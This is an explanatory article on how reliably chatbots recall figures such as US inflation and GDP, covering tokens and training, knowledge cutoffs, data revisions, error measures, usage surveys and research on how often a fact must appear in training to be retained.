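# Chatbots as a source of facts and the reliability of the figures they recall

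## What happens when a chatbot answers a question of fact?

A chatbot is a computer program that answers questions in ordinary language. The best known, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, run on large language models. These are programs trained on a huge body of text, much of it from the web, to continue whatever text they receive. People use chatbots for essays, code and advice, and also for facts they could look up elsewhere, such as a town's population or last year's unemployment rate. A chatbot can produce such a fact from what its language model retained in training, which is called *recall*. Some researchers call the result a closed-book answer. A chatbot can also fetch a web page or database entry while it answers and use its text, which is called *retrieval*. Recalled and retrieved answers can look much alike on the screen, but they go wrong for different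 reasons.

### From web text to a stated fact

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025), a Federal Reserve study of one model's recall of US economic history, gives the example of "generates", which may split into "generat" and "es". Given a stretch of text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The calculation uses the model's parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Llama-3.3-70B, which Meta released in 2024, has 70 billion of them.

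The training data is full of sentences like this one, which The Washington Times (2023) published on 12 July 2023: "Inflation slowed in June to an annual rate of 3%". A training program feeds the model the words up to "rate of" and checks what probability the model gave to the actual next token, the 3. It then calculates a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the model gave the 3 a probability of 5%, the penalty is −ln(0.05), or about 3.0; at 90% it would be about 0.1. The program then changes every parameter slightly in the direction that would lower the penalty. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

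After training, the developer could delete every page the model was trained on. The model's parameters would still make "3" a likely continuation of many phrasings about inflation in June 2023, including questions that appear on no page. The same parameters also encode French grammar and the inflation rates for other months, so nobody can open the model and find a row for June 2023. Facts repeated on many pages generally survive training better than facts that appear once.

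Dates are a weak point for chatbots. The newspaper's sentence gives a month but no year. An ABC News report by Zahn (2023), *Inflation cooled significantly in June, bringing price hikes close to normal levels*, opens by saying that prices rose 3% "last month", without naming the month or year. A reader can get both from the dateline. Crane and colleagues point out that much training text has no clear date, so a model may learn only a loose link between a number and its period.

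After this training, a model only continues text. Developers then train it further on sample conversations and on ratings of its replies, so that it tends to answer questions.

### One question, three routes

*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests what models recall about the US economy and markets. It illustrates the test with a question about US inflation in June 2023, which has four options: 3.0%, 3.4%, 3.2% and 2.8%. The official answer is 3.0%.

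Someone who distrusts chatbots can go to the source, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which measures US consumer prices. The June edition of BLS's *Consumer Price Index* (2023) is a long page of plain text and tables. Its price index stood at 305.109, against 296.311 a year earlier, and dividing one by the other gives the rise of 3.0%. But the page holds several other numbers that a hurried reader could take for "inflation":

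| Figure on the June 2023 page | Value |
|---|---|
| All items, over 12 months | 3.0% |
| All items, over one month, seasonally adjusted | 0.2% |
| All items, over one month, unadjusted | 0.3% |
| Without food and energy, over 12 months | 4.8% |
| Index for wage earners and clerical workers, over 12 months | 2.3% |
| Chained index (allows for shoppers switching goods), over 12 months | 3.4% |

So the main risk with the official table is reading the wrong row. Occasionally the table has no figure to read. Qian and colleagues note that the inflation figures for October 2025 are missing because of a federal government shutdown. Still, the reader sees each number beside its label and month.

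When a chatbot answers from recall, its software turns the question into tokens and the model computes probabilities for the first token of the reply. The software draws one, adds it to the text, and the model computes again. When the reply reaches the digits in "US inflation in June 2023 was 3.0%", the model gives some probability to wrong digits as well as the right ones. If training made 3.0 much more probable than the alternatives, the user gets 3.0. If it is only slightly more probable, the user may get a related figure instead, such as 4.0 (May), 3.2 (July) or 3.4 (the chained index). Two of the three wrong options in the test question are thus true answers to slightly different questions. Whichever number comes out, the user sees an equally fluent sentence without a link.

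Because a chatbot draws tokens at random, asking the same question twice can produce different numbers. Crane and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024 version, without search) each of their questions ten times. For growth in US economic output, the answers about the same quarter had an average standard deviation of 0.79 percentage points. Setting the model's temperature, which controls the randomness, to zero reduced this only to 0.76.

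When a chatbot searches before answering, its model first writes a query. The software runs the query and places text from the pages it finds before the question, and the model continues this longer text. The model still uses its parameters to generate the answer, but "3%" now appears in the text it is continuing. The user typically sees a short delay and then an answer with links.

This route has more steps, and each can fail. The chatbot may not search at all, or the search may bring up a page about another month. The model may take the wrong number from the right page. The page itself may also be wrong. The Washington Times gave the annual rate correctly, but its next sentence put the monthly rise for May at 0.4%, where the BLS table has 0.1%. The table does show 0.4% for April, and for May without food and energy, so perhaps someone at the paper misread a row. A chatbot that copied the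 article would give a false figure with a link to a respectable source, though the link would at least let the user check.

### Cutoffs, hallucinations and abstention

A model's *knowledge cutoff* is the date when its training data ends, as its developer states it or tests measure it. A model can't recall a figure from after that date, but it may well produce one. When Crane and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had a cutoff of April 2024, for economic figures up to 2027, it gave numbers that smoothly continued the recent trend. Its written reasoning showed that these were forecasts, but a user who looked only at the numbers could mistake them for recorded data.

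In the Federal Reserve study, errors on most of the series roughly doubled over the year before the cutoff, possibly because books and academic papers about a period appear only months or years later. Stated and measured cutoffs can also differ greatly. Qian and colleagues measured models' accuracy on dated US facts for each quarter. They set the end of a model's knowledge at the last quarter in which accuracy stayed above the midpoint between its 2015–2020 level and the level expected from guessing. For OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, that was the third quarter of 2024, which agrees with the stated cutoff of September 2024. For Llama-3.3-70B, it was the second quarter of 2021, ten quarters before the stated cutoff of December 2023. The test covers only economic and financial facts, so Llama may well give correct answers about later news of other kinds.

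A *hallucination* is a false statement that a model presents as fact. This definition is easy to apply to a capital city, but applying it to figures requires an error threshold. Suppose a model answers 3.1% for June 2023 when the true value is 3.0%. The answer is off by about 3%, so a study that counts only errors above 5% as hallucinations would not include it. The same study would include an answer of 3.4%, which is off by 13%. A study that requires the exact published digits would include both. Comparing hallucination rates from two studies therefore requires knowing the threshold each one used.

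*Abstention* means the model declines to answer or replies that it does not know. How often this happens depends a good deal on how the question is asked. Crane and colleagues' first prompts produced many ranges and failures to answer, so they added an instruction to always give a single number. In one of their tasks, Qian and colleagues offered every candidate value twice, once with the words "I know this value" and once with "I do not know this value" and a best guess. These choices affect the results, because a test that rules out abstention counts guesses that a chatbot might not give in ordinary use.

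### Figures that change after publication

A *time series* is a quantity recorded at successive dates, such as monthly inflation, daily share prices or quarterly economic growth. Figures from a time series are hard for a chatbot to recall, because the web holds hundreds of sentences about each series that differ only in the date and the number.

Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what an economy produces, adds a further difficulty because the official figure for a past quarter keeps changing. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes an "advance" estimate about 30 days after a quarter ends, but the most complete sources, such as tax records, can take months or years to arrive (BEA, 2026). The agency therefore issues a second estimate after 60 days and a third after 90, then updates the figures every autumn and overhauls them about every five years. The first figure it publishes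 is the *first print*, and any figure that later replaces it is a *revised value*.

Estimates of US economic growth for the second quarter of 2022 show how much a published figure can change. BEA's *Gross Domestic Product, Second Quarter 2022 (Advance Estimate)* (2022) reported that the economy shrank at an annual rate of 0.9%. Later estimates put the decline at 0.6%, and BEA's *2024 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2024) revised it to growth of 0.3%. That figure may change too, since BEA's *Information on 2026 Annual Updates* (2026) lists every quarter from early 2021 to early 2026 as open to revision. News reports from the summer of 2022 that describe a shrinking economy were accurate when they appeared, and many are presumably still online.

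Revisions to quarterly GDP growth are routine, though they rarely change its sign. Between 2000 and 2024, the third estimate differed from the first by 0.52 percentage points on average, according to BEA. The gap widens with time, and BEA (2023) put the average difference between the first estimate and the latest value at 1.3 points for 1996 to 2022. For example, BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised growth for that quarter from 3.4% to 4.3%. The superseded figures are available in the St. Louis Fed's online archive, *ALFRED Graph* (2026).

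A model asked about growth in the second quarter of 2022 might therefore answer −0.9%, −0.6% or 0.3%, each of which has been the official figure at some point. It might also give a figure in between that BEA never published. Crane and colleagues found signs of such blending in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They asked it explicitly for fully revised growth rates, but its answers for 1980 to 2019 best matched a weighted average of official figures, with a weight of about 0.6 on the revised value and 0.4 on the first published value.

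The inflation question is simpler. BLS treats the unadjusted index behind the 3.0% as final on the day of release, so June 2023 has one right answer. (Seasonally adjusted monthly changes can move for up to five years.)

### Measuring the error

Researchers judge how well a chatbot recalls a whole series by combining its errors into one number. The table below compares four official inflation rates from the July edition of BLS's *Consumer Price Index* (2023) with invented chatbot answers. The last two columns show the results of repeating the previous month's official value instead.

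| 2023 | Official | Chatbot (invented) | Error | Previous month | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 4.9% | 5.0% | +0.1 | 5.0% | +0.1 |
| May | 4.0% | 4.0% | 0.0 | 4.9% | +0.9 |
| June | 3.0% | 3.4% | +0.4 | 4.0% | +1.0 |
| July | 3.2% | 3.1% | −0.1 | 3.0% | −0.2 |

The *mean absolute error* is the average size of the errors, ignoring their sign. For the chatbot it is (0.1 + 0.0 + 0.4 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.15 percentage points. The *root mean square error* (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, which here is √(0.18 / 4), or about 0.21 percentage points. It is higher because squaring gives large errors more weight. June accounts for two thirds of the total absolute error but almost nine tenths of the total squared error.

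Repeating the previous month's value gives the *persistence baseline*, which has a mean absolute error of 0.55 and an RMSE of 0.68. The imaginary chatbot easily beats this baseline, but only because inflation was falling fast that spring. When a series hardly moves, the baseline also scores well, so a good score is not evidence that a model retained the figure for the month in question. Qian and colleagues found that repeating last month's value would pick the right option for 47% of their numerical facts, and they excluded those facts when they scored knowledge. The June 2023 question stays in because May's 4.0% is closest to 3.4%, which is a wrong option.

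Whether a recalled figure is accurate enough depends on its use. For someone who wants to know roughly how far inflation had fallen from 9.1% in June 2022, reading 3.4% instead of 3.0% matters little. But many wage agreements and pension plans follow the consumer price index, and on a salary of $60,000 the same error is worth $240 a year. It also depends on how much the official number tends to be revised. A recalled GDP growth rate that misses the third estimate by half a point is about as close to it as BEA's own first estimates have been on average, while a half-point error in the 12-month inflation rate is a mistake. The person asking has to make this judgement without knowing how large the error is, because anyone who had the official value would have had no reason to ask.

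## How many people ask chatbots for facts, and why?

The best evidence on how often people ask chatbots for facts comes from OpenAI, which holds the messages people send to ChatGPT. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), by OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard, used a language model to sort messages by topic, taking one from each of about 1.1 million conversations from between May 2024 and June 2025. Practical guidance, writing and seeking information together made up nearly 80% of use. Seeking information rose from 14% to 24% of use in a year, according to *ChatGPT Study*, Search Engine Journal's summary of the paper.

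"Seeking information" covers questions about people, current events, products and recipes, so a question about US inflation in June 2023 would probably count. A request to explain why inflation fell might instead count as "practical guidance", which includes tutoring, how-to advice and health questions. A request for a paragraph about inflation counts as "writing", even if the chatbot has to supply the figures. The 24% for "seeking information" therefore leaves out some factual questions and includes many requests that have little to do with figures, such as requests for recipes.

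The researchers also sorted messages by what the user wanted. OpenAI classified 49% of messages as "asking", 40% as "doing" (such as drafting a text or writing code) and 11% as "expressing" in its summary of the study, *How people are using ChatGPT*. OpenAI (2026) defines asking as seeking information or advice, so the 49% includes questions such as whether to take a job as well as requests for facts.

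### OpenAI's figures for 2026

OpenAI now publishes usage data regularly under the name Signals. The latest release, *Signals individual data* (2026), came out on 26 October 2026 and covers July 2024 to September 2026. In *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, Rijo (2026) went through all 24 spreadsheets, which describe a million messages a month. A language model sorted the messages using the same instructions as in the 2025 study. In September 2026, practical guidance was the largest category, at 28.1% of messages. Writing had fallen to 21.4%, and help with programming, maths and data analysis had dropped from 13.5% to 4.6%.

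*ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) reports that about one message in five now seeks information, nearly the same share as writing. It adds that the increase is smaller than the earlier data showed.

Part of the difference probably comes from the sampling. The 2025 study picked one message from each conversation, while Signals draws from all messages, as OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* explains. Suppose one person asks a single question about inflation and another sends nineteen messages about a cover letter. Information seeking would make up half of the sample under the first method, but only 5% of the messages under the second. If people who look up a fact tend to leave quickly, Signals will give them less weight.

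OpenAI also restated earlier months when it enlarged the monthly sample from 300,000 messages to a million. Rijo's *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (2026) shows how much this can change the figures. The 2025 study put messages unrelated to work at 53% in June 2024, whereas the restated series starts at 48.4% in July 2024. Combining the 14% from the old study with the "one in five" from the new data would therefore create a trend that appears in neither source.

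The number of questions has surely grown faster than their share of messages, because ChatGPT has gained many users. In July 2025 it had about 700 million weekly users, who sent roughly 2.5 billion messages a day. If between a fifth and a quarter of those messages sought information, users made 500 to 600 million such requests a day, including requests for recipes. By 29 September 2026 OpenAI was reporting 1.2 billion weekly users, according to *ChatGPT Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), a compilation by a web analytics site.

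These numbers leave out some groups who may ask for facts a lot. OpenAI excludes business accounts, people who opted out of training on their messages, and users who gave their age as under 18. Leaving out minors removes most school homework, and leaving out business accounts removes many of the people who look up figures for their jobs. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) lists information retrieval among the fastest-growing work tasks even on consumer accounts.

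### What surveys measure

Message logs can't show how many people never use a chatbot. The best recent source on this for the United States is *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center report on a survey of 5,119 adults conducted between 17 and 23 February 2026. In the survey, 49% said they ever use chatbots, and about a quarter said they use them daily.

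About four in ten adults use chatbots to search for information, or about four in five of those who use chatbots at all. Only 13% of adults use them to get news. About half of adults under 50 use chatbots to search for information, compared with 37% of those aged 50 to 64 and 20% of those aged 65 or older.

Press reports sometimes treat "has ever used", "uses daily" and "uses instead of a search engine" as the same thing. Pew's own wording has changed on the first of these. Before 2026 it asked, "Have you ever used an artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini, or Copilot?" Someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 could truthfully say yes. Pew now reports the share who "ever use" a chatbot, which sounds more like a current habit. It also used to ask only people who had heard of chatbots. The 2026 figure is well above the 2024 figure, but the methods changed, so the two are not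 strictly comparable.

Neither figure shows what people do instead of searching. For that, one can count searches. The web analytics firm Datos estimated that chatbots took 5.6% of searches in US desktop browsers in June 2025, up from 2.48% a year earlier, as reported in PYMNTS's *AI-Powered Chatbots Capture 5.6% of Desktop Browser-Based Search Traffic*. This count doesn't include phone apps, so it is probably too low as an estimate for all searches. But it is still a long way from the survey figures:

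| What the source measured in the US | Result | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who ever use a chatbot | 49% | February 2026 | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Adults who use one to search for information | about 40% | February 2026 | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Adults who use one daily, for any purpose | about 25% | February 2026 | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Desktop browser searches that went to a chatbot | 5.6% | June 2025 | PYMNTS |

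The second and last rows are consistent, because a person who asks ChatGPT one question a week and searches Google fifty times counts fully in the second row but hardly at all in the last.

A survey that includes only people who use chatbots for search can describe their habits, but it can't show how common such users are. For *ChatGPT as a search engine*, the software company Adobe surveyed 800 consumers and 200 marketers and business owners in May 2025, and kept only the answers of people who said they use ChatGPT as a search engine.

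Many people also read AI answers without opening a chatbot. In the Pew survey, six in ten adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and another 10% weren't sure whether they did. So someone who got a figure from a language model may truthfully tell an interviewer that they looked it up on a search engine.

### Why people ask a chatbot

Companies that sell chatbots give fairly consistent reasons for asking them for facts. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search* says users can get fast answers by asking in ordinary language, without first going to a search engine. Its examples include news, sports scores and stock quotes, and the last two are figures that go out of date quickly. A company's announcement is weak evidence of what its customers want, and the independent evidence is uneven.

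Speed and convenience are the reasons with the most direct support. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026), a draft paper by economists and information scientists, summarises earlier experiments that compared how people do tasks with and without a language model. Participants often found the model more convenient or its results better, though the experiments also pointed to over-reliance and shallow learning. These findings are partly based on participants' impressions, and a user who quickly gets a wrong figure will also find the model convenient if they don't check it.

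A second reason is that a chatbot gives one answer where a search engine gives a list of pages. Gholami and colleagues have some evidence on this from 308 people who installed software that records their browsing. In sessions that included both a search engine and a chatbot, the team counted the times people switched from one to the other and never switched back. Of these switches, 60% were from search to chatbot and 40% were the other way. People may be starting with a search and finishing with the chatbot's answer, but they may also be searching for a fact and then asking the chatbot to write something with it.

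The recordings also provide only weak evidence that chatbot answers reduce the number of websites people visit. Chatbot users visited about six websites in sessions with a chatbot and no search engine, against 17 in sessions with only a search engine. But the chatbot sessions were also shorter, and when the team compared sessions by the same person and adjusted for their length, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

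Being able to ask in plain words probably matters most to people who don't know the official terms. A chatbot user can write "inflation June 2023" and leave the choice among the official table's similar rows to the model. That saves effort, but the user may never learn that there were several figures to choose from. Search engines also accept plain questions, so this advantage is smaller than it used to be.

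It is harder to assess how many people choose chatbots so that they can ask follow-up questions. A user can ask for June's inflation rate and then write "and the month before?", which a traditional search engine would struggle with. Chatterji and colleagues describe ChatGPT as more flexible than web search, in a passage quoted in deBanked's *People Are Using AI as a Replacement for Search*. OpenAI's classifier takes up to ten earlier messages as input along with each new one, since a message like this can't be classified without its context. But the published shares are broken down by topic and purpose, so they don't include a figure for follow-up questions.

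Some people ask chatbots for facts because they feel it helps. Three in ten US adults told Pew that chatbots help keep them informed, and only 5% said chatbots make them less informed. Familiarity also seems to increase use. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start.

Six in ten adults who don't use chatbots told Pew that lack of interest was a major reason. Worries about data privacy and accuracy came next. In *How is AI changing the way people search for information?* (2026), which draws on a survey of 2,000 US adults, the polling company YouGov instead calls trust the biggest barrier to wider adoption. These findings may be about different people, because someone with no interest in chatbots has little reason to form a view of how accurate they are.

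### Do chatbots replace search engines?

Chatterji and colleagues, quoted in National Review, write that information seeking on ChatGPT "appears to be a very close substitute for web search". This is plausible as a description of the questions, since people used to type much the same things into Google. But their data consists of ChatGPT messages, and showing whether the same people searched less would require data on the rest of their browsing.

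Gholami and colleagues used browsing data from Comscore, which tracks a large US panel. They identified 4,394 desktop users who took up a chatbot between August 2023 and January 2024, meaning they used one in each of three consecutive weeks. They compared each person's browsing, from twelve weeks before that point to twelve weeks after, with that of people who hadn't yet started, in the same calendar weeks. They used visits to email sites as a rough control for time spent online.

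Visits to search engines rose around the time people started using a chatbot and then gradually declined. If chatbots simply replaced search engines, those visits should have fallen instead. The number of different websites people visited also rose and stayed higher for several weeks. The estimates for search become very imprecise towards the end of the twelve weeks, so a later fall is still possible.

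The study also compared weeks in which the same person used chatbots more or less. People made about 6.6 more search visits and visited 2.4 more websites in weeks with one chatbot visit than in weeks with none. This does not show that the chatbot caused the extra searches.

 Someone who is planning a holiday or writing a report will use more of both.

Using the same kind of data, Padilla and co-authors reached a different result in a 2025 paper cited by Gholami and colleagues. They found that people searched less and visited some types of website less after taking up a chatbot. Both teams define taking up a chatbot in the same way, so the difference must come from something else, perhaps the period studied or the controls. Until someone reconciles the two results, it is unclear from the Comscore data whether chatbots reduce searching.

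The newer recordings show that search engines were still dominant in 2025. Among people who used chatbots, only about 8% of browsing sessions included one, while most included a search engine. The participants were Chrome users on Windows, mostly recruited through Facebook advertisements, so they may not be typical. The Comscore users started using ChatGPT before December 2024, when OpenAI opened ChatGPT search to all logged-in users. A chatbot that can search the web competes more directly with Google than the version they started with.

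### Investors and ChatGPT outages

*Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2024) provides some indirect evidence from the stock market. Trading volume fell during ChatGPT outages, and it fell more for companies that had just released news, so at least some investors seem to have relied on ChatGPT to decide on trades.

It is less clear what investors relied on ChatGPT for. The effect was larger for companies with fresh news, which suggests that investors were asking it to summarise or interpret announcements, which they could paste into the chat. That differs from asking it to recall last year's revenue. An outage could also coincide with wider internet trouble that slows trading. Trading volume is a total for the whole market, so it can't show how many investors were involved or whether the answers they missed would have been correct.

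### How many questions ask for a figure?

No source measures well how many people ask chatbots for a specific figure, such as an inflation rate or a company's revenue. Gholami and colleagues come closest. They classified 66.7% of the chatbot conversations they studied as informational, but most of these asked for explanations or summaries. About 4.3% of the informational conversations, or roughly 3% of all conversations, were factual questions.

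That is about a seventh of the share for seeking information in OpenAI's data. The two groups of users differ, but the difference in definitions probably explains more of the gap. OpenAI counts asking what a central bank does as seeking information, while Gholami and colleagues would probably count it as a request for an explanation. Neither classification separates figures from names, dates and other facts.

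Both also miss figures that people get without asking for them directly. A user who wants a business plan may receive a market size, and a student who wants an essay on the 2008 crisis may receive an unemployment rate. People also seem to ask for figures directly, since NeuronFeed's *OpenAI launches Signals research platform tracking real world AI adoption* mentions OpenAI research on Americans who use ChatGPT to look up wages. Even if only one message in a hundred asked for a figure, that would have been 25 million requests a day in mid-2025. It is also unclear how many of the answers came from recall, because the share of ChatGPT sessions with search enabled has varied between 15% and 66.3%, according to Semrush data in MediaPost's *Search fills the gaps for AI chat*.

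## Why does training on web text preserve some facts and lose others?

People who ask a chatbot for a fact often reason that the fact is on the web, that the model learned from the web, and that the model must therefore have it. Spelled out, that is a chain of five steps:

1. Someone published the fact on the web.
2. The fact survived the conversion of web pages into training data.
3. The training data repeated it often enough.
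4. Training stored it in the model's parameters.
5. The model reproduces it when a user asks.

If each of the five steps worked for 90% of facts, independently of the others, only 59% would reach the user. The US inflation figure for June 2023 very likely gets through all five. The closing share price of a small company on an ordinary day in 2004 may be lost at the second step.

### Where the assumption comes from

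The idea that a language model could serve as a store of facts goes back to Petroni and colleagues in 2019. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how they turned known facts into sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and checked how highly a model ranked the right word. The models had no access to outside sources. BERT-large, an early Google model, did best. A year later, Roberts and colleagues found that larger models hold more facts, according to Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026).

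In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues found that a model's accuracy on a question depended strongly on how many training documents mentioned the person, place or thing the question was about. Since then, researchers have mostly debated which facts a model keeps.

*Can Language Models Act as Knowledge Bases at Scale?* (He, Wang and Wang, 2024) trained existing models directly on 46 million facts from Wikidata, a public database, rather than on web text. The best model, LLaMA-2-13b, scored 82% on a sample of 10,000 of those facts, with partial credit for overlapping words. All the models did better on common entities and relations than on rare ones. So a model can absorb tens of millions of facts, but it still loses some when the data is clean and deliberately repeated in training, and web text is neither clean nor arranged to teach facts.

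### From web page to training text

Many training sets start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The pages come as HTML, the code a browser uses to lay out a page. To extract the text, developers run a program that discards menus and adverts, but it often damages tables.

Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, compared three programs that extract text from web pages. jusText looks for blocks of ordinary sentences and generally removes tables. trafilatura keeps tables but can lose the contents of cells. resiliparse keeps the cells, separated by spaces, but sometimes merges columns. Among open training sets, Nemotron-CC uses jusText, FineWeb uses trafilatura and DCLM-Baseline uses resiliparse.

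A row of the official inflation table might reach a model as "All items 305.109 3.0 0.2", with the column headings far above it or missing. A reader couldn't tell from that string alone which number covers twelve months and which covers one.

To see whether this matters, the team trained models with 7 billion parameters on a mix of 80% general web text and 20% pages containing data tables. The team then asked the models questions about tables supplied in the prompt.

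| Program used on the table pages | Score on table questions (%) |
|---|---|
| None (no extra table pages, twice as much training text) | 1.1 |
| jusText | 1.6 |
| trafilatura | 3.7 |
| resiliparse | 11.9 |

The scores measure how well a model reads a table it is given, so they are only indirect evidence about recall. But if a figure appears only in tables that jusText deletes, the model is never trained on it.

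The choice of extraction program also affects which pages are included. When the team ran the same quality filter on the output of all three programs, 61% of the pages that passed did so for only one program. Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *AICC*, likewise found that common extractors flatten complex tables into unstructured text. They built a better extractor, and models trained on its output scored about one percentage point higher across 13 general benchmarks. The gain is small, but few of those benchmarks depend on tables of figures.

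These results are for open training sets. The companies behind the main chatbots rarely describe how they extract text in such detail, and they may add tables in other ways.

Language models clearly do retain some tables. *Elephants Never Forget* (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on well-known datasets that students use to practise statistics. Both models could continue the opening rows of every tested dataset that was public before 2021, and they had essentially memorised four of them in full, including the passenger list of the Titanic. For two others, on incomes and house prices, the test found no sign that the models had retained rows from the middle. These datasets probably appear in thousands of tutorials, often with the first few rows printed as an example. A table of monthly price indices is unlikely to be reproduced as often.

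### How often a fact has to appear

A model rarely learns a fact from one sentence. Each encounter with the fact changes the parameters slightly, and training on other text then partly undoes the change. If the encounters are too far apart, the model forgets more between them than it gains from each one. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) uses the term "learnability threshold" for the longest gap at which a model can still learn a fact, and suggests that the gaps between mentions of rare facts exceed this threshold however long the training lasts.

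*What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) trained models on natural text mixed with invented biographies. The models rarely learned facts that they saw eight times or fewer. They needed roughly 10 to 100 exposures to reach the various levels of recall that the study tracked. These numbers are only a rough guide, since they will shift with the size of the model and the amount of other text.

Studies of real facts also find that models are more likely to recall those that appear more often in their training data. OLMo is a family of models with public training data, so researchers can count how often a fact appears. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that OLMo's chance of recalling a fact rose steadily with the logarithm of that count, so going from 10 mentions to 100 helps about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural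 Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found a similar relationship for whole passages that models reproduce word for word.

However, frequency does not fully explain which facts a model retains. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked which facts models gained and lost between training checkpoints. The models learned roughly 8% of the facts that appeared only one to ten times in an interval, and forgot roughly 5% of those that appeared more than a thousand times. The bar for learning was low, since a fact counted as learned after one correct answer. It may also matter when a fact appears in training and under what name.

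Counting how often a fact appears on the web also overstates how often it appears in the training data, because developers remove duplicate pages. They may keep only one of a hundred copies of a news agency report, but keep all of a hundred articles that state the same fact in different words. Removing duplicates probably harms recall of figures more than recall of other facts, since websites tend to copy tables and market reports unchanged, but none of these studies tested that.

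### How much a model can store

Researchers measure storage in bits. One bit can record the answer to one yes-or-no question, so picking one of N equally likely values takes log₂ N bits. Li gives the example of an institution's founding year. If it could be any year from 1500 to 2025, there are about 500 possibilities, so storing the year takes about 9 bits. An inflation rate between −2% and 15%, given to one decimal place, has about 170 possible values and takes about 7.4 bits.

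In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much knowledge a model can store. They invented people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer, so they knew exactly how many bits of information the full set contained. They trained models of many sizes on short biographies of these people and calculated how many bits each model must have stored to be as accurate as it was. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, almost regardless of their design. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which by their estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined.

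*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that models store about 3.6 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues trained models on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn, and measured how much the trained models helped to compress them. Their figure is higher than the 2-bit estimate, probably because it includes everything a model retains about a sequence, whether or not a question could retrieve it. The 2-bit estimate is more relevant to someone asking a chatbot about inflation. Both estimates come from artificial data, and the largest model Morris and colleagues trained had 1.5 billion parameters, so applying the estimates to commercial chatbots is an extrapolation.

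Several things reduce the capacity in practice. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored only 1 bit per parameter when each fact appeared 100 times in training instead of 1,000. Storing each parameter less precisely makes a model cheaper to run. Using 8 bits for each parameter did not reduce the capacity, but using 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

When seven eighths of the training text was junk, a model's capacity to store facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20. For facts that appeared 1,000 times, it fell by a factor of only 1.3. Adding a special label to the start of the useful text, much as a web address might identify its source, reduced the twentyfold loss to twofold. A model can therefore learn which sources are rich in facts, provided the training text identifies them.

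Model size also matters for real facts. Li tested 93 open models, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,400 questions ranging from common knowledge to the research fields of little-known computer scientists. Accuracy rose in proportion to the logarithm of the parameter count, which accounted for 91% of the differences between models. In a similar set of 100 models, release date made no measurable difference. Newer models can reason much better than older ones of the same size, but by this measure they don't hold more obscure facts.

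### Recall as a function of size and frequency

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined size and frequency in one formula. They asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million published works, to rural school dropout prevention, with 32. An automated service checked the 8,913 references they returned against scholarly databases. Each reference received a score between 0 and 1, based on how many details matched a real publication and whether it was relevant.

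The formula rests on 16 of the models, which have known sizes and a comparable design:

quality = σ(1.48 · log₁₀ P + 0.46 · log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The curve is flat at the bottom, where a model makes up almost everything, steep in the middle, and flat again near the top. Putting in some round numbers gives these predicted scores:

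| Model size | 100 works on the topic | 10,000 works | 1 million works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| 70 billion | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| 405 billion | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

The team explains the shape with a theory of how models store facts. In this theory, a model holds many more facts than its internal space has independent directions, so the facts overlap and interfere with one another. Repetition strengthens a fact's signal, and a larger model has less interference. The model recalls a fact correctly when the fact's signal is stronger than the interference. The data fit this theory but would also fit others, and the team presents it as a motivation for the formula, not a derivation.

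Model size alone explains 42% of the variance in the scores, and topic frequency explains another 18%. The remaining 40% includes the effect of differences in training, since models of the same size sometimes differed by as much as 0.23 in quality.

According to the formula, making a model ten times larger helps as much as having about 1,600 times as many papers on the topic. Repetition can still matter a lot, because S counts papers, and a new paper usually adds new facts instead of repeating old ones. Citations to a work are a better measure of repetition. Larger models recall less famous works. The median work that Llama 3.1 recalled correctly had 2,419 citations for the version with 8 billion parameters and 806 for the version with 405 billion.

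A small model can retain a book's title and author but not its date, so the numbers it gives may be wrong even when the names are right. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters returned nine references on political science, and eight of them were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* (1971), with different years of publication.

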